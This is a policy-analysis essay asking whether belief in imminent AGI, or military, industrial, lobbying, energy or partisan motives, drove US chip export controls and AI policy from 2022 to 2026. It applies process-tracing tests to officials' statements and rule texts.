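# Separating belief in near-term AGI from other motives behind US AI security policy

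## The policies, the belief and why their link is disputed

The United States government has treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security since 2019, and has moved much faster since 2022. It has limited which computer chips China may buy, paid companies to build chip factories at home, pushed to build data centres faster and loosened the rules on AI developers. Some observers think these policies rest on the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is only a few years away, and that the first country to build it will gain a large and lasting advantage. Others attribute the policies to more ordinary motives, such as military rivalry with China, support for a domestic industry or pressure from companies.

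The dispute is hard to settle because both camps can describe the same policy accurately. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, gave military and human-rights reasons. It said China uses these chips to build weapons, speed up military planning and watch its own citizens. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same rules as an attempt to throttle China's AI ambitions, made by officials who had grasped how much computing power the most advanced models would need. Chips that train a language model can also help to design a missile,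 so an official who worried about only one of those uses could have written much the same rule.

### The terms

No agreed definition of AGI exists, and the differences matter when an official uses the word. OpenAI's charter uses the term for systems that work with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most jobs with economic value. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told senators in 2024 that people generally mean systems roughly as smart or capable as a human. Both definitions appear in Hendrix's (2024) transcript, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI more demandingly, as a system that equals or exceeds human ability in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every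 task". Most researchers would call that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection of papers, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each chose their own definition, but most had in mind a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or beyond the human level with some autonomy.

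So two people in Washington who both expect AGI soon may expect quite different machines. The term "super intelligence" can also confuse readers, because since September 2026 an executive order has made it the federal government's name for AI of every kind, including chatbots and spam filters, which is unrelated to its technical sense.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions, and the largest models require many thousands of specialised chips working together. Scaling laws describe an observed pattern in which a model's prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, training data and compute together. Developers can therefore estimate how well a larger model will predict before paying to train it. The curve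 measures errors on the training task, such as guessing the next word of a text, and doesn't show at what point a model becomes AGI. Anyone who concludes from the curve that AGI is near is adding their own judgement.

Export controls require a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad. They strongly restrict access to AI chips because, as CSIS explains, a small number of companies in the United States and allied countries make the chips, the design software and the manufacturing equipment.

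Chip controls can look like AGI policy. If more compute leads to better models, and better models lead to AGI, then a country that controls the supply of chips can slow its rival's progress toward AGI. But chip controls also slow a rival's weapons design, code-breaking and surveillance, and policymakers can want that without having any opinion about AGI.

### The decisions at issue

- August 2022: President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which pays for chip factories and chip research in the United States.
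- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security required licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment (the "October 2022 controls").
- October 2023 and December 2024: the Bureau tightened those controls, first to catch chips that the American chipmaker Nvidia had redesigned to slip under the limits, then to cover the fast memory that AI chips need.
- October 2024: Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, which told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect American AI developers from foreign spying.
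- January 2025: the Bureau issued the AI diffusion rule, which, according to the law firm Steptoe, would have required licences worldwide for certain advanced chips and put the first export controls on model weights.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply, and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime.
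- July 2025: the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which the White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes as nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security.
- August 2025: the Commerce Department began to license sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, and DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Nvidia would hand the government 15% of the revenue.
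- December 2025: Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's stronger H200 chip in return for a 25% surcharge, as Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025).
- September 2026: Trump signed the order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), and which leaves the legal definition of the technology as it was, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

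From October 2022 to January 2025, each change to the export rules tightened them. Later in 2025, the government loosened them by dropping the diffusion rule and reopening sales of two chips. But the Bureau's announcement of the repeal, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), came with new warnings to industry about using Chinese chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models.

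A steady belief that AGI is near, combined with the view that China must not have the chips to build it, cannot explain policy in both periods. Someone who thinks the belief drove policy throughout could reply that fewer people who held it may have had influence after January 2025. They could also reply that the new officials may have held it too but concluded that the United States wins if the rest of the world builds its AI on American chips. Fortune (2025) reported two considerations around the H200 decision, the fear of helping China compete in AI and the wish to develop the field with American companies such as Nvidia. But if the same belief can justify both banning a chip and selling it, as the second reply implies, we can predict little about what officials will do from knowing that they hold it.

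### The belief in Washington

By the autumn of 2024, politicians were publicly voicing the belief that AGI was near. On 17 September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a hearing on AI oversight by calling AGI "very far from science fiction" and adding that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 essay against racing for AGI, quotes the line as evidence of Washington's fixation on the idea. The essay leaves out what Blumenthal said just before, when he spoke of AGI in 10 or 20 years.

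Both figures match Toner's testimony at the same hearing. She told the senators that many people inside the leading companies think they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some think it could take as little as one to three. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, called three years plausible. So Blumenthal was probably passing on what witnesses had told the committee, which is weaker evidence than a forecast of his own. He concluded that companies engaged in high-risk AI development should be licensed and held legally liable when their products do harm, neither of which concerns chips. A legislator can therefore take near-term AGI seriously and want more regulation at home, where the Trump administration has wanted less. Toner also observed that people in public and policy conversations often treated human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, which suggests that belief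 in near-term AGI was not yet widespread there.

Two months later, the belief appeared in a formal recommendation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan panel that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. Its report of 19 November 2024 contains 32 recommendations, and the commissioners singled out ten as the most important. The first of the ten was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, named after the American effort to build the atomic bomb. The commissioners asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority label, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

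This is the strongest public statement of the belief from an official body in the period, but it is incomplete. The commissioners were clear about the benefit of being first but gave no date for AGI. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that carries the recommendation, discusses AI alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, and argues that a lead in any technology with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. That argument is about competition with China in general. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI programme, told Axios in February 2025 that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, which is a reason to prepare for AGI even without being sure it is close. The Commission also only advises Congress, which can ignore its recommendations.

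The diffusion rule is the decision most clearly linked to the belief. TIME reported in January 2025 that recent advances, including OpenAI's o3 model and a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had hardened some US officials' view that restricting China's access to AI was essential. In TIME's summary, these officials thought that whichever superpower reached AGI first would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. TIME did not name them. The person it quoted in favour of the rule, Gregory Allen of CSIS, was outside the government at the time. He said that it "matters a lot that the United States gets there before China".

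The hearing, the Commission's report and the TIME article all date from at least 23 months after the October 2022 controls. They show that the belief had reached Washington by late 2024, but they are poor evidence of what officials thought in 2022. The closest evidence from that year is a September statement by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. Someone who expected AGI soon would say this, but so would someone who expected AI to improve radar and logistics and remembered how valuable the American lead in electronics was in the Cold War.

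### Five other explanations

Five rival accounts recur in arguments about these policies. On the military account, Washington restricts chips because China's armed forces use them, which is the reason the Bureau of Industry and Security gave in 2022. On the industrial account, Washington wants chip factories, jobs and secure supplies at home. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory, told its staff that the October 2022 controls aligned with the CHIPS Act's aim of restoring American leadership in semiconductors. On the lobbying account, companies get the decisions that profit them. Trump said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had asked for looser export limits, as Ruwitch (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20*. On the energy account, an administration that already wanted more power plants and faster permits used data centres' demand for electricity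 to argue for them. On the partisan account, Republicans removed Biden's AI rules because Biden had made them and because Republicans opposed regulation. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still lists eliminating "overreaching and harmful" Biden policies among the president's achievements.

Several of these motives can apply at once to the same decision, or even to the same official, and public statements often fit all of them. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing advanced AI models because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Fortune (2026). A president racing to AGI could have said this, but so could one who dislikes regulation or wants American companies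 to outsell Chinese ones.

### Why the motive matters

If belief in near-term AGI drove a policy, the policy should change when the belief does. Allen's defence of the diffusion rule shows this dependence unusually clearly. Nvidia had objected that the rule would hand market share to China. Allen granted that it might push buyers toward Chinese suppliers, but not fast enough to matter, because a chipmaker needs five to ten years to turn even huge investments into machines that can make advanced chips, and China does not have that long if AGI is near.

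If AGI is three years away, a cut-off leaves China without replacement chips during the years that matter, and the lost sales seem worth it. If it is fifteen years away, the same cut-off gives Chinese companies a strong reason to build their own chip industry and enough time to finish it, and American companies lose the market as well. An official who backed the rule on Allen's grounds should turn against it on learning that AGI is fifteen years off. An official who backed it to keep chips out of Chinese weapons over the next few years has much less reason to change position. Both would support the rule today, so one could only tell them apart by asking what would change their minds or by watching what they do when forecasts shift.

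The same goes for anyone who wants to influence policy. New evidence that AGI is near or far should influence officials who act on the belief that it is near. It should have little effect on officials who want to undo a predecessor's rules or who respond to Nvidia. An election should affect the first group more, and Nvidia's sales prospects in China should affect the second group more.

The answer matters to foreign governments too. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe and expect about AGI, regardless of what the technology can do. A government that fears its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon may attack before that happens. Chinese officials therefore have reason to ask what motivates American chip controls. If Washington is denying technology to a military competitor, as it has done for decades, it will probably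 weigh the controls against trade and bargain over them. If it thinks the next few years will settle the rivalry for good, it will sacrifice far more to stay ahead, and Beijing would be unwise to expect a deal.

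## Stating the claim so that evidence can count against it

Almost any finding can be made to fit the claim that belief in near-term AGI drove American policy. If an official mentions AGI, a supporter of the claim counts that as confirmation. If no official mentions it, the supporter can reply that officials kept the belief to themselves. To make the claim testable, one has to ask whether the officials involved would have made the same decision, at the same time and in the same form, if they had thought AGI was decades away and everything else had been the same, including China's army, the chip industry and the party in power.

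### Four questions in place of one

A belief can alter a policy without being the reason the policy exists, so this counterfactual test works better as four questions:

- Would the government have taken the measure at all?
- Would it have acted when it did?
- Would it have covered as many products, companies and countries?
- Would it have aimed the measure at the same thing, for example at the training of large AI models and not at weapons design?

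For chip controls, asking whether the government would have acted at all is probably the least useful of these. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Biden's national security adviser praised the first Trump administration for stopping China from getting the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. He called this a "choke point technology restriction" that Biden's team then took forward. Washington was therefore already exploiting China's dependence on foreign chip technology before Biden took office, and some further controls would probably have followed in any case. It remains open whether belief in near-term AGI made them earlier, broader or more focused on AI.

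In summer 2025, on the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan said that the original aim of the controls was to avoid handing a serious competitor an input it could use against the United States. He said language models then made officials "think differently about what exactly is inside the yard", referring to his slogan "small yard and high fence", which means strict controls on a short list of technologies. On his account, progress in AI changed how much the controls covered but was not why they began. However, he was recalling events from almost three years earlier, and being impressed by language models is not the same as expecting AGI.

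The counterfactual test fails when a decision is overdetermined. If fear of China's army and belief in near-term AGI would each have been enough to produce the same rule, removing either one would leave the rule in place. The test would show that neither motive made a difference, although together they did. The questions about timing, breadth and aim help here, because two motives that could each produce a rule will rarely produce it in the same month with the same limits.

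### Three beliefs about AI

People who argue about these policies often run together three beliefs:

- AI matters for military power.
- More compute will keep bringing fast, general progress in AI.
- AGI is a few years off, and the first country to reach it will gain a large and lasting lead.

Only the last is the AGI-imminence belief, which includes thinking near-term AGI is likely enough to plan for, even without being certain of it. Each of the three can justify restricting chips. An official who expects AI to improve steadily for decades, without ever matching people at everything, still has a reason to restrict them.

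The beliefs are easy to confuse because the second can lead to the third. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes this step in *The AI Balance of Power*. Many leaders of AI companies expect scaling laws to continue, and if they do, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. But he adds that progress may need different kinds of models and new breakthroughs, and may run into bottlenecks. Even if superintelligence arrives on that schedule, a lasting lead is a further assumption, because rivals might copy it within months. The third belief also doesn't need the second. Someone who expects AGI to come from a clever algorithm that runs on modest hardware has less reason than most to care about chips.

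The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the chip controls largely to two ideas. One is compute governance, the view that governments can control AI development by restricting hardware. That view depends on compute being essential to progress, which is something like the second belief. The other is the search for choke points, which works for any technology a rival cannot make itself and requires no view about AI. Both ideas could have produced strict controls even if nobody in government had expected AGI soon.

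Even an official who speaks openly can be hard to classify, as Sullivan shows. When the podcast's host asked how "AGI pilled" he was, meaning how convinced he was that AGI is near, he said he took very seriously the possibility of transformative AI within a couple of years, and had done so in office. He thought governments should plan for it, but he did not think it certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. That meets the first half of the AGI-imminence belief. He did not commit to the second half, saying it was too soon to settle questions about enduring advantage. He also didn't say when in his four years in office he began to take near-term transformative AI seriously, which matters a great deal for judging the motives behind a rule issued in October 2022.

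### What a case for racing assumes

Believing that AGI is near does not by itself give a government reason to race for it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing in order to argue against it, and find that it rests on four assumptions: AGI is technically feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other country is already racing or is likely to start.

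Their standard is stricter than the AGI-imminence belief in two ways. First, they speak of a race only where reaching AGI first is the *primary* driver of a country's decisions on advanced AI. A belief can change the date or breadth of a rule without being the primary driver. Second, they exclude people who expect great benefits from AI but no path to domination. An official who expects a large military and economic lead, and thinks talk of world domination is silly, still holds the AGI-imminence belief. So evidence that the United States was not in a full race to AGI would not rule out the belief having had an effect.

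A country that races, in their account, prioritizes slowing its rivals and not slowing its own AI developers. Neither administration consistently did both. Biden's officials restricted chip exports, but they also wanted safety rules and opened talks with China on AI risk, which Sullivan described to CNN (2026). Trump's officials opposed rules at home but approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. This is fairly good evidence against the claim that a wish to reach AGI first governed all of American AI policy in either period, but much weaker evidence about any single decision.

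Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set out the racers' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither competed. In their example, a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. Only the order of the numbers matters. Racing gives a higher payoff both against a rival who holds back (4 against 3) and against one who races (2 against 0). An official who accepts these payoffs should want to race even after learning that China isn't racing, while one who wants to race only because China is racing should no longer want to. How officials respond to news about China's plans can therefore help show which way they reason.

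The authors themselves doubt that reaching AGI first would give a country a decisive advantage. A country might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals, and rivals can shrink a lead by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. Someone who agrees could expect AGI within three years and still see little point in spending heavily to be first.

### How different beliefs lead to different chip policies

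Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, work through the consequences of such disagreements in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or planning to imitate. Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds. The four in which China is racing lead to quite different advice on chip controls:

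| | Breakthroughs are hard to copy | Breakthroughs are easy to copy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | Tighten controls as far as the government can enforce them, at every layer of the chip supply chain | Nearly useless if China has its own alternative chips; otherwise a way to buy time |
| AI levels off | Keep controls to slow China, but avoid hindering the spread of American AI abroad | Little benefit, and in extreme cases a handicap in the contest for foreign markets |

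The belief that AGI is near belongs in the top left, since a lead lasts only if rivals cannot copy it quickly. Directly below it is the case where AI never reaches superintelligence, and the paper still favors controls there. How far the controls go is therefore a better clue to a belief in near-term AGI than support for controls alone, especially whether officials accept serious damage to American sales abroad.

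An official in the top right may be certain that superintelligence is coming and still care little about chip controls, because they expect China to copy the result anyway. So a decision to sell chips doesn't prove that the seller thinks AGI is distant. Inferring a belief about AGI from a chip policy also requires knowing whether the official expected China to copy the result.

Sullivan has not said which world he thinks is real. He told CNN that the heads of major American AI companies would choose the top left, but he called easy copying "totally credible" because Chinese companies can test a released American model and build something close to it fairly quickly. The article describes what each belief would recommend, not what Sullivan believed when he helped write the controls in 2022.

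### Whose belief counts

Staff usually draft a policy and a senior official approves it, and their reasons may differ. An adviser might write a strict chip rule because she expects AGI by 2030, and a cabinet secretary might sign it to keep chips from the Chinese army. The adviser's belief may still have influenced the rule even though the secretary did not share it, because without her there might have been no draft, or a narrower one.

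The political scientist Alan Jacobs describes a real case of staff settling a policy in a chapter on how to test whether ideas affect decisions (*Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, 2013). Conservative ministers in Britain first designed a scheme that would build up a fund to pay for future pensions. A committee of civil servants rejected the fund because they thought politicians would not resist spending it, and in 1925 Britain adopted a scheme that paid pensions out of current revenue. Ministers made the final decision, but their officials' belief had already removed the fund as an option.

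Jacobs also explains that this kind of evidence can mislead, because staff may propose what they expect their superiors to accept, and politicians may hire experts to provide respectable arguments for something they already want. In both cases the staff may sincerely hold the belief without it affecting the outcome. One check is to follow people with known views as they enter and leave government. If their belief mattered, policy should shift after they arrive and weaken after they leave. The departure of many of Biden's advisers in January 2025 is hard to use as a test, because the president, the party in power and the lobbyists with access changed at the same time.

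A claim about AGI belief should therefore specify who held the belief and at what stage they acted. Following Jacobs, it should also show that they applied the belief to the decision and that the belief did not just reflect their interests. The last condition matters here because AI companies gain when US officials think that AGI is near and that American developers need government help. An official who wants the companies' support therefore has a reason to agree with them.

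### Grading the evidence

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to explain single decisions. They work out what each explanation implies about how the decision came about, and then look for those details in the record. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the resulting tests into four kinds, building on work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. Applied to AGI belief and the October 2022 controls, they look like this:

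- An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to stay in contention, but passing does not prove it. Somebody who shaped the controls must have held the belief before 7 October 2022.
- Passing a *smoking-gun test* nearly proves an explanation, but failing does it little harm. An example would be a memo from September 2022 in which an official chose a chip limit because of an expected date for AGI.
- A *straw in the wind* nudges the odds slightly. A speech about staying ahead of China in AI is a straw, since it fits nearly every explanation.
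- A *doubly decisive test* confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Single findings rarely do this in social science, but several weaker ones together sometimes can.

The September memo would not rule out the rival explanations, because the same official might also have feared China's missiles. Bennett, in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014), makes the general point that a smoking gun supports one explanation without excluding others. A finding helps decide between explanations only if it is discriminating evidence, meaning that it is more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the finding under one explanation by its probability under another.

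The strength of a piece of evidence also depends on background knowledge. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dead horse trainer was carrying a surgical knife. The knife nearly proves that he meant to injure a horse if such knives are extraordinary, but is only a hint if they are unusual. Similarly, a chip limit based on the speed of connections between chips would look like strong evidence of concern about large AI models to someone who thinks only AI training needs such connections, but much weaker evidence to someone who knows that weapons simulations also use many linked chips.

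Missing evidence needs similar care. Jacobs found that German officials designing a pension scheme in the 1880s never discussed the risk that later governments would raid its fund. He could treat their silence as evidence because he had fairly complete transcripts of closed meetings. Nobody outside government has such a record for 2022. In January 2026, The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reported that Sullivan had convened a planning exercise in 2022 on an AI arms race with China, with scenarios ranging from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". The results are classified. If AGI was among the scenarios, then officials were at least discussing it, which would help the AGI explanation pass a hoop test, provided that the exercise came before October. But governments also rehearse events they think unlikely. While such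 records stay closed, the lack of a smoking gun is weak evidence either way.

### What to expect under each explanation

For each of the six explanations, the table lists the evidence to expect if it were the main reason for a decision. The AGI row assumes the full AGI-imminence belief, including the view that rivals cannot quickly copy a lead.

| Main reason | Texts | Timing | Winners and losers | Money |
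|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-imminence belief | Internal papers estimate when AGI will arrive and explain why being first matters | Action follows new forecasts or surprising models, with a rush to finish before AGI is due | Leading AI developers gain; chip sellers lose the Chinese market despite their protests | Early, large sums for compute, for protecting models from theft and for preparing for AGI |
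| Military competition | Weapons, intelligence and named Chinese military buyers | Action follows Chinese military advances and extends older controls | Suppliers to China's army lose; harmless civilian buyers get exemptions where possible | Steady defence budgets for putting AI to use |
| Chip industry policy | Factories, jobs and secure supplies | Action follows shortages and the slow passage of laws | Manufacturers in the United States gain, including makers of older chips with no role in AI | Subsidies and tax credits for factories |
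| Company lobbying | Wording close to company submissions | Action follows meetings, filings or donations | Companies with the best access gain, even against the advice of security staff | Relief for the company, sometimes with a payment to the government |
| Energy politics | Power plants, fuels and permits, with AI as one reason among several | Plans predate the AI boom | Favoured fuels gain, even where others would power data centres sooner | Support for favoured fuels |
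| Partisan deregulation | Complaints about the previous president's rules | Early in a new term, alongside unrelated repeals | Regulated companies of many kinds gain | Cuts to the agencies that write or enforce rules |

Many cells overlap, and the useful ones are those where two rows differ. Military and AGI motives both predict restrictions on China, but an official worried about the Chinese military should accept chip sales to a harmless Chinese company if its harmlessness could be reliably checked, while one worried about AGI should oppose sales to any leading Chinese AI developer. Sullivan says such a distinction can't be meaningfully enforced because Chinese technology companies have close ties to the military. If he is right, the military motive can also justify broad controls, so their breadth is weaker evidence for the AGI explanation than it first appears.

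The AGI row also has to be settled before anyone looks at the evidence. Otherwise, a supporter can say the belief explains both a ban on a chip and its later sale.

### Common errors

Public statements are often the least reliable evidence of motive, though they are the most tempting to use. Jacobs warns that politicians exaggerate high-minded reasons and hide selfish ones, so researchers who trust speeches will overrate the influence of ideas. He suggests checking the details of a policy against its stated purpose. For example, President George W. Bush promoted his 2001 tax cuts partly as a quick boost to a slowing economy, but much of the money came late and went to wealthy people, who were the least likely to spend it.

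The bias in officials' public statements about AGI has probably changed direction. In 2022 an official who feared sounding like a science-fiction fan had reason to leave AGI out of a speech. By 2025 winning the AI race was a respectable argument for almost any policy, so officials had reason to use it. Private remarks are better evidence but still imperfect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Biden's senior officials were blunter in background conversations than in public, and that everything came back to stopping China from getting ahead in AI. That is good evidence that rivalry with China mattered more to them than they admitted, but it doesn't distinguish the AGI explanation from the military one, and officials who brief reporters are still trying to shape the story.

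Another error is to assume that evidence for one motive counts against the others. Collier's original scheme treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive, but in a 2019 addendum he endorsed the political scientist Sherry Zaks's argument that rivals can also be compatible. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan said he saw himself as an advocate and designer of domestic industrial policy, including on chips, and was also responsible for semiconductor export controls. His support for chip factories is almost no evidence of whether he feared Chinese AI. Company and energy motives can overlap in the same way. In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, Huang praised the Trump administration's pro-energy policies because the AI industry cannot grow without power.

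People also project later views onto decisions made in 2022. The description of a June 2025 podcast episode, *The Story* (2025), presents the CHIPS Act as one part of a strategy to counter China's AI ambitions, although Biden signed it in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sullivan told The Verge in 2026 that the administration had restricted chips "for use for training of frontier AI models", but the official announcement in 2022 gave military and human-rights reasons. Sullivan's account may be more candid, or it may reflect what AI had become by 2026. Only documents from 2022 could show which.

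The same caution applies to Trump's officials, whose positions have changed within a single term. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May 2026 that the administration was reviving government review of powerful models before release, although its AI adviser, David Sacks, had attacked a "doomer industrial complex." By July, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026), the government had told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even though it wanted to export American AI. Sacks's 2025 statements about AI risk are therefore weak evidence of why the government restricted those models in 2026.

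## Separating AGI belief from military competition in official texts and testimony

Military competition is the hardest explanation to separate from belief in near-term AGI, because both predict that Washington will keep advanced AI chips out of China. Telling them apart requires looking at which uses of the chips officials had in mind and what they said about AI before ChatGPT made it a popular topic.

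### The military case

The government itself gave the military explanation for the October 2022 controls. Their full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), starts with several paragraphs of reasons, nearly all about weapons and surveillance. The Bureau wrote that China used supercomputers and advanced chips to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It cited an American intelligence assessment from April 2021 that China meant to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

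These worries were at least five years older than GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI language model that helped to convince several of Biden's future advisers of the importance of compute. The rule also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that companies may supply only with a licence. The Bureau had added four of them in February 2015 over supercomputers that it believed China used for work on nuclear explosives, five in June 2019 over very fast supercomputers and military ties, and seven in April 2021 for supporting China's military.

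A purely military aim can also explain why the ban covered all of China. In CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen recalled that in 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for the military. The university got the chips through shell companies, and its later supercomputers still ran on them. Allen concluded that the Biden administration had given up on distinguishing military from civilian customers, because China's policy of military-civil fusion gives the army the best commercial technology.

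The date of the China controls also has a possible military explanation. Three weeks before the Bureau issued them, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, told a technology conference that the restrictions the United States and its allies had placed on Russia earlier that year had forced it to put dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could weaken an adversary on the battlefield over time, as well as keep technology from it.

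Some of the people who worked on the policy say AI was not their main concern. Graham Webster interviewed more than ten former officials and policy experts for WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* (August 2025). Some of them pointed to reports that a Chinese company may have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer, and that the supercomputer then helped develop hypersonic missiles for the People's Liberation Army. An official who believed those reports could want tighter controls without relying on any forecast about AI.

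Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department from spring 2022 after more than three decades at the Pentagon, told WIRED that whether or not AI was near a turning point, military planners would still prefer an adversary whose technology lagged behind. His reasoning makes it fairly clear that he would have backed controls without expecting AGI.

But the White House proposed the plan, not Estevez. Soon after he took the job, two White House officials, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, told him they were planning something big and would need his help. He also remembers the White House wanting to restrict more items than Commerce did. His reasons help explain why Commerce went along with the plan, but not why the White House proposed it or wanted to go further.

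### Why the stated reasons leave out AGI

The Bureau did not mention AGI in its reasons for the rule. This is only slight evidence against the AGI explanation, because the Bureau had to give reasons that fitted its legal powers.

The clearest example is the part of the rule about people, which requires Americans to get a licence before they help advanced Chinese chip factories, even if they don't know what the chips are for. Its legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the government to control what Americans do in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence services. The Bureau therefore had to connect chip factories with something on that list, and it argued that faster chips make it easier to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. An official whose real worry was AGI would have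 had to write much the same passage, since AGI is not on the list.

In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, Schneider and Zhang (2022) discussed the rule within days of its release with Wolf, a former Bureau official who now represents companies it affects. He said that since the Cold War the government had mostly controlled items with a recognisable link to a weapon, such as chips hardened against radiation or parts that work at the frequency of a military radar. The 2022 rule reached further back in the supply chain, because modern weapons need advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which need special machines, which need American engineers to keep them running. Wolf had no doubt that most uses of all these things were commercial. A government that wants to restrict mostly commercial goods will naturally emphasise their military uses.

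He also pointed out that the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy must all clear anything the Bureau publishes. The Bureau was writing for companies and courts, and any mention of AGI would have needed approval from all four departments at a time when few people in Washington discussed the subject. So the Bureau would probably have left AGI out even if belief in near-term AGI had shaped the rule, and its silence is little evidence either way.

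The rush to publish is ambiguous too. The Bureau skipped the usual public comment period, citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. Officials who thought AGI was close would be expected to hurry, but Wolf suggested a more ordinary reason, that companies would have shipped as much as they could to China if the government had announced its plans in advance.

The chip ban's data-transfer threshold does point toward AI. The Bureau wrote a separate control on chips and other items bound for Chinese supercomputers, the kind of machine that weapons designers use. The chip ban applied to any Chinese buyer, but it covered only chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Allen read the second condition as a way to single out chips that companies link together in data centres to train and run large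 AI models. China could still buy powerful chips that work alone, such as those in game consoles.

Someone who favours the military explanation can answer that a control on supercomputers works only if the seller knows where the chips will end up, and that the shell companies of 2015 had shown how easily buyers could hide this. Weapons simulations also need linked chips, so the limits alone don't show what officials feared. One official's public explanation of the limits at the time helps to show this.

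### What officials said before ChatGPT

On 30 September 2022, a week before the rule and two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chhabra took questions at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank (transcript in Brookings' *Global China*, 2022). He was then senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Asked about letters in which the Commerce Department had just told Nvidia to stop selling its best chips to China, Chhabra said the limits combined computing power with the speed of connections to other chips. He said the government was concerned about what some countries were doing with such chips in modelling and with "large language models, but obviously, weapons development as well".

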